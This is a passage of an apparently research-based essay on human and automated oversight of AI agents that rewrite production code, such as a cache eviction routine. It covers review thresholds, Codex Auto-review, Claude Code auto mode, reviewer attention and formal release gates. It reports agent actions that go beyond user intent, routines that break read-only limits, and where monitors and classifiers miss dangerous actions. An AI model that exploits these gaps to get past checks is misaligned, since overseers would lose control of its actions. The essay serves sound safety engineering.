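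The scheduling code has its own trigger, a function that sets when to make a new plan for dividing work among the processors. The trigger is part of the policy, so the model rewrites it along with the planning method. In one test with ten points at which conditions could change, the evolved code made nine plans under volatile traffic and two under stable traffic. A fast, simple planner made ten plans in both cases, and a slow, thorough one made a single plan. The evolved code processed 12 per cent more tokens per second than the better of these two planners on volatile traffic, and 19 per cent more on stable traffic. Because the model evolved the timing and the planning together, the test does not show how much the timing contributed.

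Across its main experiments, Autopoiesis reduced completion time by 34 per cent on average compared with three existing systems, all of which used fixed, human-written policies. The evaluation doesn't include a system that rewrites its code only after a detector fires, so it doesn't show whether constant rewriting is worth it. In tests on a mixed group of processors, a rewriting cycle took less than ten minutes under volatile traffic and less than eight under stable traffic. Starting from the previous cycle's best code shortened most cycles, by 79 per cent on average, though it did not help after a large shift.

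With constant rewriting, saturation cannot be missed for long, but safety depends more on the verification procedure. A storage service that released a new routine every ten minutes would release about 1,000 a week. If the procedure let through one bad routine in a thousand, about one a week would reach customers. If a detector triggered a rewrite only twice a year, the same procedure would let a bad routine through about once every 500 years.

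The third system, described in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), has an explicit detector. It lets an agent write new instructions for itself after the agent does badly on a task. The agent changes text rather than code, but the timing problem is similar. A low score halfway through a long task may only mean the agent has not finished, so the detector follows the scores over time.

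After each turn, an evaluation service gives the agent scores between 0 and 1 for progress and coherence. The detector stores the best score so far and counts the turns since the last gain of at least 0.02. It reports a stall if ten turns pass without such a gain and the best score is still below 0.5, and a regression if a score falls more than 0.15 below the best. Other metrics then check the latest turn for a specific failure, such as a wrong tool call. Only a confirmed failure becomes a test case for judging new instructions.

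This trigger is automatic, but the published figures raise doubts about how often it started revisions. The detector needs at least 11 scores to register a stall, one to set the best and ten without a gain. In 12 of the 16 runs, the median series had ten scores or fewer, so at least half of the series in those runs were too short. In one run, the detector fired a rounded 0.000 times per session, yet the system issued 376 notices of trouble and the agent proposed 129 new instructions. Other signals must have started most of the revisions there, perhaps the optional check on the final outcome.

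Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how window length affects the results. They used a window of ten turns, while the software's default is five. The agent scored higher with the system than without it in all 16 comparisons, though only two differences were statistically clear. Because the detector, the new instructions and the checks were switched on together, these comparisons cannot show whether the detector fired at the right times.

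Their development work also shows how a detector's own measurements can be misleading. The AI models that scored the agent marked it down for reading the system's notices, which was part of its job. In a sample of their explanations, 14 per cent cited this behaviour as a fault, and 31 scores were wrongly zero. New guidance to the scoring models reduced these figures to 0.17 per cent and one. A storage service's hit rate could be misleading in a similar way if it included the service's own replays or health checks.

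| System | What starts a revision | Kind of trigger | Tested apart from the rewriting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReForge | A new network arrives | External; the researchers set the order | No |
| Autopoiesis | The previous cycle ends | Automatic and continuous | No |
| Self-Healing Harness | Scores stall or drop, or another check fails | Automatic | No |

To test a trigger separately, engineers would keep the rewriting method the same and vary only when it runs. For example, they could use recorded traffic with known changes to compare a detector with a weekly schedule, counting missed changes, needless rewrites and time spent below the required level.

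### Is the detector harder to build than the code it guards?

Tan claims that detecting saturation is "harder than the competence it guards", because the detector has to determine whether a whole way of making decisions is still adequate. His evidence is again the self-driving car that hands control back to a driver. The car has to detect that it is about to leave the conditions it can handle, early enough for the driver to take over. He offers no measurements from software.

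Part of the problem is ordinary change detection. A one-line formula with known error rates can detect a fall in the cache hit rate. Correlated samples make the formula less accurate, but the problem is still change detection, which is much easier than writing a good eviction routine.

Showing that no setting would work is different, because it means ruling out every setting. When a tuner fails to find a good setting, either none exists or the search was poor. The storage service can find out which by testing all 200 combinations on recorded requests. This works because customers' requests depend very little on what the cache has dropped, so a recording fairly tests settings that were not in use when it was made. Tan himself notes that computer systems have simulators that are reliable and take few resources to run, though he mentions this as an advantage for verification. It helps the detector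 just as much, and for this service his claim looks too strong.

The claim is more convincing where engineers cannot test every combination of settings. A scheduler with 30 numerical settings has far too many combinations to replay. In other systems, a different setting would have changed the recording. A video player that had chosen a lower bitrate, for example, would have downloaded the next piece of video at a different moment, perhaps over a faster or slower connection. He and Liu's simulator can calculate the result because it has data on the network's capacity at every moment. They note that a real service would have to estimate that capacity from its download logs, which makes the replay approximate.

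Even a complete search of the settings doesn't show whether new code would do better. If customers start to read every object only once, no eviction routine can produce many hits, and a rewrite would waste effort. Engineers can rule out some rewrites by calculating an upper limit on the hit rate. For a cache of equal-sized objects, the highest possible hit rate comes from always dropping the object whose next use is furthest in the future. A live routine can't do this because future requests are unknown, but engineers can calculate the rate by replaying recorded requests. If the best setting reaches 86 per cent and the maximum is 87, no rewrite will meet the 88 per cent requirement, and the engineers need more memory or a lower target. If the maximum is 97 per cent, a rewrite may help. When objects differ in size, the exact maximum is much harder to compute, but engineers can still calculate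 a limit that no routine can exceed.

In He and Liu's results, the final rules scored 1.794. Choosing the best of the five algorithms for each dataset would have scored 1.861, and the best possible sequence of bitrates, calculated with the whole episode known in advance, scored 2.123. Choosing the best algorithm for each dataset would therefore close only about a fifth of the gap between the rules and the ideal. This suggests that the five algorithms are close to saturation, but doesn't prove it. The rules can switch algorithms in the middle of a video, so they could score above 1.861, and nobody knows how much of the remaining gap an algorithm could close without knowing the future.

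The most direct way to find out whether new code would be better is to write some and test it. A round of ReForge took 2.6 minutes, and the 28 rejected candidates never replaced the working rules. When a needless attempt is this quick and harmless, a crude detector is good enough. But the speed depended on a simulator that ran 415 times faster than the ordinary one. With the ordinary simulator, a single acceptance test would have taken about 4.6 hours. A precise detector is more useful when each attempt is slow, when a bad candidate might pass the checks, or when outsiders can craft traffic to trigger rewrites.

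Tan's car example also requires advance warning. The tests above react only after performance has fallen. The storage service could get some warning by replaying recent traffic through all 200 combinations every week, even when nothing seems wrong. If the best result falls from 91 per cent to 90 and then 89 over three weeks, the agent can start on a new routine before it drops below 88. This works for gradual changes, but it would give no warning of a nightly job that a customer starts without notice.

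## Deciding which proposed changes go to a person

Changes outside the storage agent's limits always go to a person. Inside the limits, the agent may release a new eviction routine once the routine passes every gate. But gates only catch faults that someone thought to test for, so the engineers may want to read some routines before release. They can't read everything if agents are also changing the company's other programs, so they need a way to choose which routines to read.

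### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worthwhile when the loss it should prevent is larger than its cost. Let p be the probability that a change will cause harm if nobody reviews it, L the average loss from a harmful change, r the share of harmful changes that reviewers catch, and c the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, harm occurs only if the reviewer misses the fault, so the expected cost is p × (1 − r) × L + c. The second figure is lower when

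p × r × L > c

Suppose a harmful change costs the company $50,000 on average, reviewers catch 60 per cent of them, and a review costs $150, including the interruption to the engineer's other work. The threshold for p is then 150 / (0.6 × 50,000), or 0.5 per cent. Any change more likely than that to cause harm should go to a person.

The hard part is estimating p. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, splits expected loss into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm despite the controls around it, and the average severity of that harm. The product of the first two is p. If a new routine has a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault, and later checks stop nine in ten such faults, p is 0.5 per cent. Better checks therefore reduce the number of changes people need to read. The formula is true by definition, so its result is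 only as good as the estimates engineers put into it. Srivastava also advises against putting a price on harms that have no natural price. Engineers can have a person review any change that risks such harms, whatever the formula gives.

The rule above leaves out the cost of waiting. If a good routine would save $20 an hour and the engineer replies after 16 hours, the delay costs $320. This brings the total cost of asking to $470 and raises the threshold to about 1.6 per cent.

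### Why harmful changes still get through

Suppose the company's agents propose 1,000 changes a week, of which 10 would cause harm. The average risk is 1 per cent, which is above the 0.5 per cent threshold. With no other information, people should review all 1,000 changes. At 20 minutes each, that would take 333 hours a week, the work of more than eight full-time reviewers.

A detector can reduce the number of changes that people review. With 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it flags 9 of the 10 harmful changes and about 49 of the 990 harmless ones. People then review about 58 changes a week, which takes about 19.5 hours. Roughly 15 per cent of the flagged changes are harmful, compared with 0.1 per cent of the rest. Reviewing the rest as well would cost about $141,000 a week and prevent an expected loss of only $30,000.

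But people catch only 60 per cent of the 9 harmful changes they receive, so 3.6 get past them. Adding the one that the detector missed, an average of 4.6 harmful changes a week still go through. A detector with perfect recall would lower this only to 4.0. Better reviewers would help more:

| Share of harmful changes that reviewers catch | Threshold for p | Harmful changes that pass each week |
|---|---|---|
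| 80% | 0.375% | 2.8 |
| 60% | 0.5% | 4.6 |
| 30% | 1% | 7.3 |
| 10% | 3% | 9.1 |

The threshold for sending a change to a person rises as reviewers get worse because each review prevents less harm. A company with inattentive reviewers would save money by asking them to review fewer changes, but it would still release most of its harmful changes.

### What each signal misses

The simplest signal is a fixed rule about what a change touches. For example, the storage engineers could require review of any routine that alters how the cache counts memory. Such rules are fast and predictable. Meta's RADAR, the system in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, applies them first. It sends people any open-source code and any code covered by financial-reporting law. It also keeps a record for each standard prompt its coding agent uses. A prompt qualifies for automatic release only after 60 days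 with no production incidents, few reverted changes, and enough released changes to make the record meaningful.

A rule of this kind can't account for what the code does. Suppose a new eviction routine removes the object with the highest score instead of the lowest. The change is one word in a file that the agent may edit, and it makes the cache discard its most useful objects. Error alarms may not catch the mistake either, since every request still gets a correct answer. In *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, Iyer (2026) argues that alarms based on error rates miss many failures of AI agents because detecting them requires understanding what the agent did. She bases this argument on a model of how teams work, not on observations of teams.

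A risk score learned from past incidents can combine many weak clues. Meta says its score can, for example, flag 10 per cent of changes and catch 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. In the 1,000-change example, that would mean 100 reviews and 4 missed harmful changes. Meta had earlier used the score during code freezes, when the company restricts releases, according to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024). The system blocked any change that scored above the threshold, but managers could make exceptions for a set list of reasons.

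The accuracy of a risk score depends on which features of a change it uses. Kurup (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, tested a score on changes at Prime Video and on a public dataset, and found an average recall of 83 per cent. Code complexity was a much stronger predictor than the number of lines changed, which was noisy. The one-word eviction fault would probably look safe on both measures. A score trained on past incidents may also miss kinds of mistakes that agents make but engineers rarely did.

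A second AI model can read the code itself. RADAR's review model approves a change only if every part falls into a safe category, such as removing unused code, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Anything else goes to a person. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. Engineers reverted the released changes a third as often as other changes, and the released changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so both rates would be low even if its review added nothing. According to the paper, experts examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have detected none of them.

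Engineers can also run two reviewers and ask a person when the two disagree. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4 per cent of them. But reviewers may share blind spots, a risk that Gong and colleagues raised for AI checkers. If they share all of them, both will miss the same 20 per cent, and no person will be asked about those changes.

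The proposing model's own doubt is the weakest signal. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) asked language models to propose operations on jobs, files and user accounts, using information that was partly out of date, and to state their confidence. That confidence separated safe proposals from unsafe ones about as well as chance, and 87 per cent of proposals fell into the highest of ten confidence bands. The models were fairly small, with at most 31 billion parameters, but a larger model would have the same difficulty because it can't express doubt about a change it can't see. Stated doubt is still a good reason to ask a person, as long as engineers don't treat confidence as a reason to skip the review.

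### Automatic review in Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. Users previously had to approve anything beyond that or turn the restrictions off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, in which a separate agent approves or denies each request to leave the sandbox. This agent considers what the user asked for, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. It is meant to block actions such as deleting data, exposing passwords or weakening security settings.

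In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. It gives a reason with each denial. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other three. The system also stops the agent after repeated denials.

Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of real requests. OpenAI's own traffic contains few dangerous actions, so it used synthetic cases to measure what Auto-review misses. Auto-review denied 90.3 per cent of the synthetic cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. This rate is close to the 90 per cent recall in the example above, but it may not hold for real mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review is not a security guarantee and is not designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

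Anthropic offers a similar feature in its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules first allow edits within the project folder and harmless actions such as reading files. A classifier, which is also a language model, checks the rest in two stages. The first stage is quick and tends to block actions. The second reasons more carefully about any action the first flags. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

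The second stage reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, false alarms fell from 8.5 per cent with the first stage alone to 0.4 per cent with both. On 52 real overeager actions, misses rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change does not authorise overwriting its history.

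Both products review an agent's actions rather than the quality of its code. Codex could write a faulty eviction routine inside its sandbox, and Claude Code could write one in the project folder, without triggering a review. A review would start only when the agent tried to deploy the routine, and the reviewer might approve the deployment if the user had requested it. The storage service would still need a person or program to check the code.

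### How much attention reviewers pay

The 60 per cent catch rate is an assumption, and people may do much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but this alone proves little because most of the commands are probably safe. The company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, partway through a coding session. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

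The testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the results while making auto mode the default for many customers. Code review also differs from answering prompts. Users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people handle frequent small requests than of how an engineer would review one new eviction routine. If reviewers caught only 13.6 per cent, though, 8.8 of the 10 harmful changes in the example would pass each week.

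The same experiment shows why adding a second reviewer can help little. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and people rejected only 6 of those (5 per cent). This is well below their overall rejection rate, which suggests that people and the classifier tend to overlook the same commands, though 6 is a small number. Both allowed the other 110, so a rule that escalated disagreements would have missed them all.

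The best detector also depends on how attentive reviewers are. Suppose Claude Code's classifier had the same error rates on the company's 1,000 weekly changes, and every flag went to a person. Compared with using both stages, using only the first would add about 80 reviews a week, costing $12,000, and would flag about one more harmful change. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the harmful changes flagged to them, the extra flag prevents an expected loss of about $31,000, so the first stage alone is better. If they catch 13.6 per cent, it prevents only about $7,000, so using both stages is better.

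Reviewers can give each change less attention when they have more to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of changes each engineer merged. They examined 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The volume of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

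The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The total number of changes tripled, from every 100 at the start to about 310 by the end. Of these, the number that received a comment rose from about 39 to 65, and the number that did not rose from about 61 to 245. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

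The share of changes that engineers later reverted did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues point out that reverts miss many defects and incidents. The company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may see different results.

AI review covered 84 per cent of changes by the end, up from about 19 per cent, but it is less clear whether such tools relieve reviewers. The survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) do not support the idea that AI review solves the problem of a growing workload. The interviews suggest that teams may adopt these tools because they already have too much to review, so it is hard to tell how the tools themselves affect workload.

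If a company's reviewers have 15 hours a week for 19.5 hours of work, the queue will grow by about 13 changes a week unless they rush. Instead, engineers can rank the flagged changes by p × L, review the top 45 properly and leave the others unreleased. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking which code people no longer read. The storage engineers could also measure their catch rate by occasionally adding a change with a known fault to the queue, as long as the release system will not deploy it.

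### What to show a reviewer

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that a reviewer may appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence needed for a decision. For example, a short list of edited lines and passed tests may not show which of the agent's decisions were riskiest.

An engineer reviewing a new eviction routine should see why the agent wrote it. The request might show that the best hit rate from tuning was 86 per cent, below the required 88. It should also include the differences from the current routine, the hit rate for each customer in the replay, and the routine's declared and actual memory use. If a detector flagged the change, the engineer needs the reason. Meta's developer interface, for example, showed the risk score, the reasons for it, and possible ways to lower it.

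The agent's own explanation needs more care. Anthropic hides Claude's messages from the classifier so that they can't influence it to make a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse when it was given Claude's messages and tool outputs. People may be open to the same influence, although the tests did not involve them. The storage engineers could read the code and results before the agent's explanation. One developer in the *Level Up!* interviews did something similar with an AI reviewer's comments, looking at the line of code that a comment referred to before coming to a conclusion.

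Besides information, Srivastava lists time, competence, independence and the authority to intervene as conditions for effective human control. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, after which a rejected change can still run, from a gate that stops it. For reviewers' authority to work in practice, the storage service's release system should refuse any flagged routine that lacks a recorded approval.

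### Approvals that go out of date

An engineer approves a change for the service as it is at that moment. For example, she might approve a routine at 5 p.m. for release the next morning. If a colleague halves the memory available for the cache's records overnight, the routine will no longer fit. But if the colleague only corrects a comment in a configuration file, a release system that blocks the routine after any change will block it unnecessarily.

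Zheng, Long and colleagues measured how often this happens with different checks. They used 16 operations, such as granting a user a role or deleting an unused file, and changed the data between the agent's proposal and the moment it took effect. Some changes made the operation unsafe, and others were harmless. The researchers then compared three checks, each made at the moment of writing to the database:

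| Check | Operations blocked after a harmless change | Operations safely completed, all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 29.0% |
| Has the record that the agent used changed? | 80% | 38.1% |
| Do the listed safety conditions still hold? | 0% | 74.4% |

With no check, 45.5 per cent of operations had an unsafe result. Each of the three checks reduced this to zero for the kinds of change the safety conditions covered. The researchers chose the mix of harmless and dangerous changes, so the percentages would differ in a real service.

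The third check protects only against problems that someone has listed. In five further tests with unlisted problems, it allowed the unsafe operation every time. One of those operations granted a role after the approval for it had expired. The two broader checks stopped that operation and two others, but missed the remaining two, where the relevant change was in a different database table.

Blocking too often also uses up reviewers' time. Suppose the service changes before the release of 30 approved routines, and the change matters for only 3 of them. Blocking all 30 means 10 hours of repeat reviews instead of one hour. Reviewers who keep seeing the same routines may also start approving them out of habit. The storage engineers could attach conditions to each approval, including an expiry time, the memory limit and the interface version, and require a new review only if one of them no longer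 holds. The release system should record these values itself. When Zheng, Long and colleagues relied on the version number the model supplied, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe writes.

A clear explanation reduces pointless retries. When the researchers told agents only that a version had changed and gave them possibly outdated data, the agents tried the unsafe operation again in 48.2 per cent of cases. When the researchers told agents which condition had failed and its current value, the rate fell to 1.6 per cent.

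### Waiting for a person or switching automatically

How long the company can wait for an answer depends on what is running in the meantime. A new eviction routine can usually wait for approval because the current one keeps working. If the current routine has a cache hit rate of 86 per cent instead of the required 88, about 2.3 million extra requests go to the disks during a 16-hour wait, which slows responses but loses no data.

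If a released routine starts to fail, however, the runtime monitor should switch to the engineers' own routine at once and notify an engineer, who can then investigate without time pressure. Suppose the failure costs the company $2,000 an hour and an engineer takes half an hour to respond. Waiting would cost $1,000, while switching might cost a few dollars in lost speed.

This division fits Tan's advice, drawn from self-driving cars, to prefer a verified fallback over a hurried handover. He also warns against relying on a person to watch. A person must continuously monitor a car at level 2 of the standard driving automation scale. Tan calls this the worst arrangement because the driver's attention fades as the car gets better at driving.

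He gives no figures for fading attention, but the fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment fits his account. The comparison with driving has limits. Unlike a driver with only seconds to respond, a tired engineer can pass a review to a rested colleague. A car can also reach safety by stopping at the roadside, but the storage service has to keep answering 2,000 requests a second, so its fallback must be a complete working version that can handle that load.

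The engineers also have to decide what happens if nobody responds. In RADAR, an approved change from an automated source goes live after a set delay unless a person rejects it first. This default is reasonable when the risk is below the review threshold. Above the threshold, the change should wait in a queue for approval, like the queue that *AllPath* (2026), a trading agent, places between each proposal and its execution. If the deadline passes without approval, the current routine stays in service and the agent has to resubmit the change.

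## Verifying a change before and during its release

Suppose the regeneration trigger has fired and the agent has written a routine that scores each object by how recently and how often it was used. Before the first gate, the release system freezes this candidate by storing the code with a fingerprint that changes if any character changes. An edited routine is a new candidate and has to start again at the first gate, because earlier results may not hold for the edited code.

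The cheap gates come first, so that most bad candidates fail before they use much machine time and long before they reach a customer.

### Static checks and the eBPF verifier

Static checks examine code without running it. In the eviction routine, they can reject calls to functions outside an approved list and writes to fields that the interface marks as read-only. They take seconds and cover code that no test runs. Such a check should have stopped the four routines in Dwivedula and colleagues' experiment that altered read-only counters.

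The eBPF verifier, which the Linux kernel runs before it loads a custom scheduler, is a much stronger static check. It works through the possible paths of a program one instruction at a time and records what each variable could contain at that point, including the smallest and largest possible values of a number. Suppose a routine reads entry i of a table with 200 entries, numbered 0 to 199. If the code first tests that i lies in that range, the verifier accepts the read on the path where the test succeeds. Without the test, it rejects the program, even if i would never exceed 199 in practice.

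A program that passes the verifier stays within the memory it may use, calls only the functions that the kernel permits, and finishes. The verifier also tracks certain kernel objects that a program borrows, and rejects any program that could release one twice. It stops after examining a million instructions, so it rejects some safe programs because they are too complicated.

The kernel's verifier does not check whether the program makes good decisions. A routine that removes the most useful object instead of the least useful one would pass. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of MorphSched's attempts, most of the rejected schedulers had passed the kernel's check but missed their performance targets. The verifier has also had bugs that let unsafe programs through.

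### Tests, recorded traffic and hostile inputs

Tests run the routine on small cases with known answers. One test might fill a three-object cache, read two of the objects again, add a fourth, and confirm that the routine removes the object that wasn't reread. Hundreds of such tests run in a minute or two. Writing them takes much longer, and they show only that the routine works in those cases. The tests missed the double-free bug in Dwivedula and colleagues' experiment because none of them triggered it. If the agent writes both the routine and the tests, it may misread a requirement the same way in each, and the faulty code will then pass the faulty test.

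The next gate replays recorded traffic through a simulator. A week of traffic is about 1.2 billion requests, which take 20 minutes to replay at a million requests a second. The simulator estimates the hit rate for the whole service and for each customer. The estimate applies only to traffic that resembles the recording, so it does not cover a job that a customer starts next month.

The agent had last week's traffic while writing the routine, so replaying that traffic will probably make the routine look better than it is. The engineers can wait a day and use traffic that arrived after the freeze. Waiting would cause about 3.5 million extra disk reads, if the new routine would have raised the hit rate from 86 per cent to the required 88. They also need to check the simulator, because in Dwivedula and colleagues' second experiment the simulator relied on the memory use that routines declared,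 and some used more. Running part of the recording on a real server with a fixed memory limit would reveal any undeclared memory use.

Recorded traffic contains few deliberate attacks, so a separate gate tests the change with hostile inputs. For example, if a cache holds 1,000 equal-sized objects and a customer reads 1,001 objects in a repeating cycle, LRU always drops the object needed next, and the hit rate is zero. The new routine also counts uses, so it may resist this pattern. But a customer could read a few worthless objects thousands of times, and their high counts would keep them in the cache for hours.

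Engineers can write some of these patterns by hand and generate others with a fuzzer, a program that produces large numbers of odd inputs and keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code. They run the fuzzer alongside a tool that stops the routine at any misuse of memory, since a double free may otherwise cause no visible failure. This gate can reveal faults but can't prove that none remain. It has no natural end, so the engineers have to set its length in advance, such as one night on ten machines.

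### Proving selected invariants

A proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to try, but only for a precise statement about a precise description of the system. In the faster design, for example, the service accepts new objects into the cache and copies them to disk a few seconds later. The invariant to prove is that evicting an object never destroys its only up-to-date copy.

A small model of this design might have three objects and room for two of them in the cache. Each object is either on disk only, in the cache with a current copy on disk, or in the cache without one. That allows 19 states: one with an empty cache, six with one object in the cache and twelve with two. A program called a model checker can start from the empty cache and try every possible read, write, copy and eviction until it has covered every reachable state. If the routine evicts only objects with a current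 copy on disk, no sequence loses data. If it may evict anything, the checker finds a two-step counterexample in which the service accepts a new object and the routine evicts it before the copy reaches the disk.

The check takes less than a second, but engineers need much longer to write the model and keep it in line with the code. A result for three objects does not prove the same result for three million, although many design faults appear in very small models.

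A model checker can be wrong too, and a faulty one is hard to notice. If a bug made the checker skip evictions, it would report that the invariant holds for both versions of the routine. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, therefore supplies every invariant with deliberately broken models that the checker must reject. The invariants concern a runtime for AI agents in which one component must approve each action by issuing a single-use permission. The checker found no violation in any of the intact model's 291 reachable states. It found a four-step counterexample in a model where actions could bypass the permission, a five-step one in a model that accepted the same permission twice, and an eight-step one in a model where an agent kept acting after a stop order. The test suite checks for these rejections, so a change that disabled the checker would fail a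 test.

Soni also has to show that the model matches the running code. To do this, Soni replays logs of the runtime's actions through the model, and a release fails if the code produced a sequence that the model does not allow. The model accepted a million legal sequences and rejected a handmade one containing a bypass. The million sequences were synthetic, so they are weaker evidence of a match than logs from real use. The original invariants passed unchanged through six later releases, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. But Soni wrote the runtime, the invariants and the broken models, and acknowledges that the results are self-graded. The proofs also leave out the learned parts of the system, such as the function that scores an action's risk.

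The storage engineers can test their other gates in the same way, by submitting deliberately faulty routines. One might remove the highest-scoring object, another use more memory than it declares, and a third free memory twice. If the procedure stops all 300 of 300 such routines, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it passes no more than about 1 per cent of faults of these kinds. The estimate doesn't cover faults unlike the planted ones.

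### The specification gap

A proof or a test suite covers only the requirements somebody wrote down. A routine that empties the cache after every request satisfies the invariant about stored copies and still gives customers correct answers. The replay would reject it, because the engineers also wrote down a minimum hit rate. They may have left out that choosing an object must take less than a microsecond, or that one customer must not be able to push all of another's objects out of the cache. A routine that breaks an unwritten requirement can pass every gate.

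*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a new robot grasping module that grips 40 per cent harder and skips an optional alignment check before each grasp. The force stays below the safety limit, so each action on its own complies with the rules. But the procedure for recovering from a failed grasp depends on the alignment check, and no rule records that dependence.

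Engineers can narrow the gap by treating the current version as an extra specification. Qin and colleagues compare the old and new versions on success, timing, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries, and flag a new version that succeeds more often but gets sharply worse on a safety measure. The storage engineers could compare memory use, decision time and each customer's hit rate. They would also get false alarms, because a new routine should differ from the old one in some respects, and they would miss changes in anything they hadn't chosen to measure.

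### Approval by several AI reviewers

A reviewer who reads the code may notice a problem that is on nobody's list. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, give this task to a panel of AI models. Their system reviews changes to cloud infrastructure, such as opening a firewall or deleting old backups. Each reviewer has a role, for example security auditor or database administrator, and can read information about the system but cannot change anything. A change may go ahead if

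Σ w(i) c(i) ≥ τ

The sum runs over the reviewers who approve. Here w(i) is a reviewer's weight for that kind of change, and c(i) is its confidence, which the system calculates largely from past accuracy rather than from the confidence the model reports. The threshold τ rises with the possible damage. Reviewers in critical roles can also veto a change, and the panel may not include two reviewers whose past errors were too closely correlated. The component that applies the change independently determines who should have been on the panel, so a compromised coordinator can't substitute reviewers who are more likely to approve.

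He and Yu tested the system on 120 unsafe and 250 safe changes, with five runs of each:

| Who approves | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent, reviewing its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A panel using several models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

A panel of copies did no better than an agent checking its own work, with the two results inside each other's margin of error. The panel of copies also used a compact model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding copies. The mixed panel's advantage is too large to be due to chance. When He and Yu kept the different models but gave every reviewer the same general role, unsafe approvals rose from 0.3 to 14.8 per cent, so the roles seem to matter a lot. The riskiest changes went to seven reviewers, which took a median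 of 4.12 seconds and cost about two cents.

Adding copies of a reviewer helps so little because their errors are correlated. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly approve 20 per cent of harmful changes, and a change needs all three votes. If their errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of harmful changes get through. If the reviewers instead make the same judgement in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the panel approves 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 10.4 per cent of harmful changes. That is 13 times the rate for independent reviewers and about half the rate for a single reviewer.

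He and Yu also simulated increasing correlation using the reviewers' recorded results:

| Correlation between reviewers' errors | Mixed panel approves | One-model panel approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| 0.75 | 2.6% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 21.0% |

The mixed panel remains fairly safe at moderate correlation, but its unsafe approvals more than triple as the correlation rises from 0.75 to 1. A company therefore has to know the correlation between its own reviewers, which is hard to measure because good reviewers rarely make mistakes. He and Yu's estimates came from 100 scenarios, of which only 30 were unsafe.

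The scenarios were synthetic, and the main results exclude 30 ambiguous ones with incomplete evidence. None involved reviewing code, so the 0.3 per cent figure may not apply to reviewing an eviction routine. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes a theoretical limit on checks of individual agent actions. The information available to reviewers determines the best possible trade-off between missing violations and blocking harmless actions, and no combination of reviewers with only that information can beat it. For the storage service, this suggests giving the reviewers different evidence as well as different roles. One could read the code, another the replay results for each customer, and a third the record of memory use.

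### Running the candidate on copied traffic

In a shadow run, a second server handles a copy of live requests with the candidate routine, while customers get their answers from the current version. This shows how the candidate behaves with real timing, many requests at once and today's traffic. For instance, it can reveal that the candidate slows down when two requests try to update the same object, which a simulator that handles one request at a time cannot show.

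Because nobody uses the candidate's answers, a shadow run misses anything that depends on them. If the new routine made responses slower, customers' programs might resend requests and add to the load, but in a shadow run they never receive the slow responses. The engineers also need a spare server and must prevent the copy from writing to storage or adding to customers' bills. Reads can also strain the real disks. If the service copies all its traffic and the candidate has a hit rate of 10 per cent, the shadow run sends them 1,800 extra requests a second. Copying a small share of the traffic avoids this.

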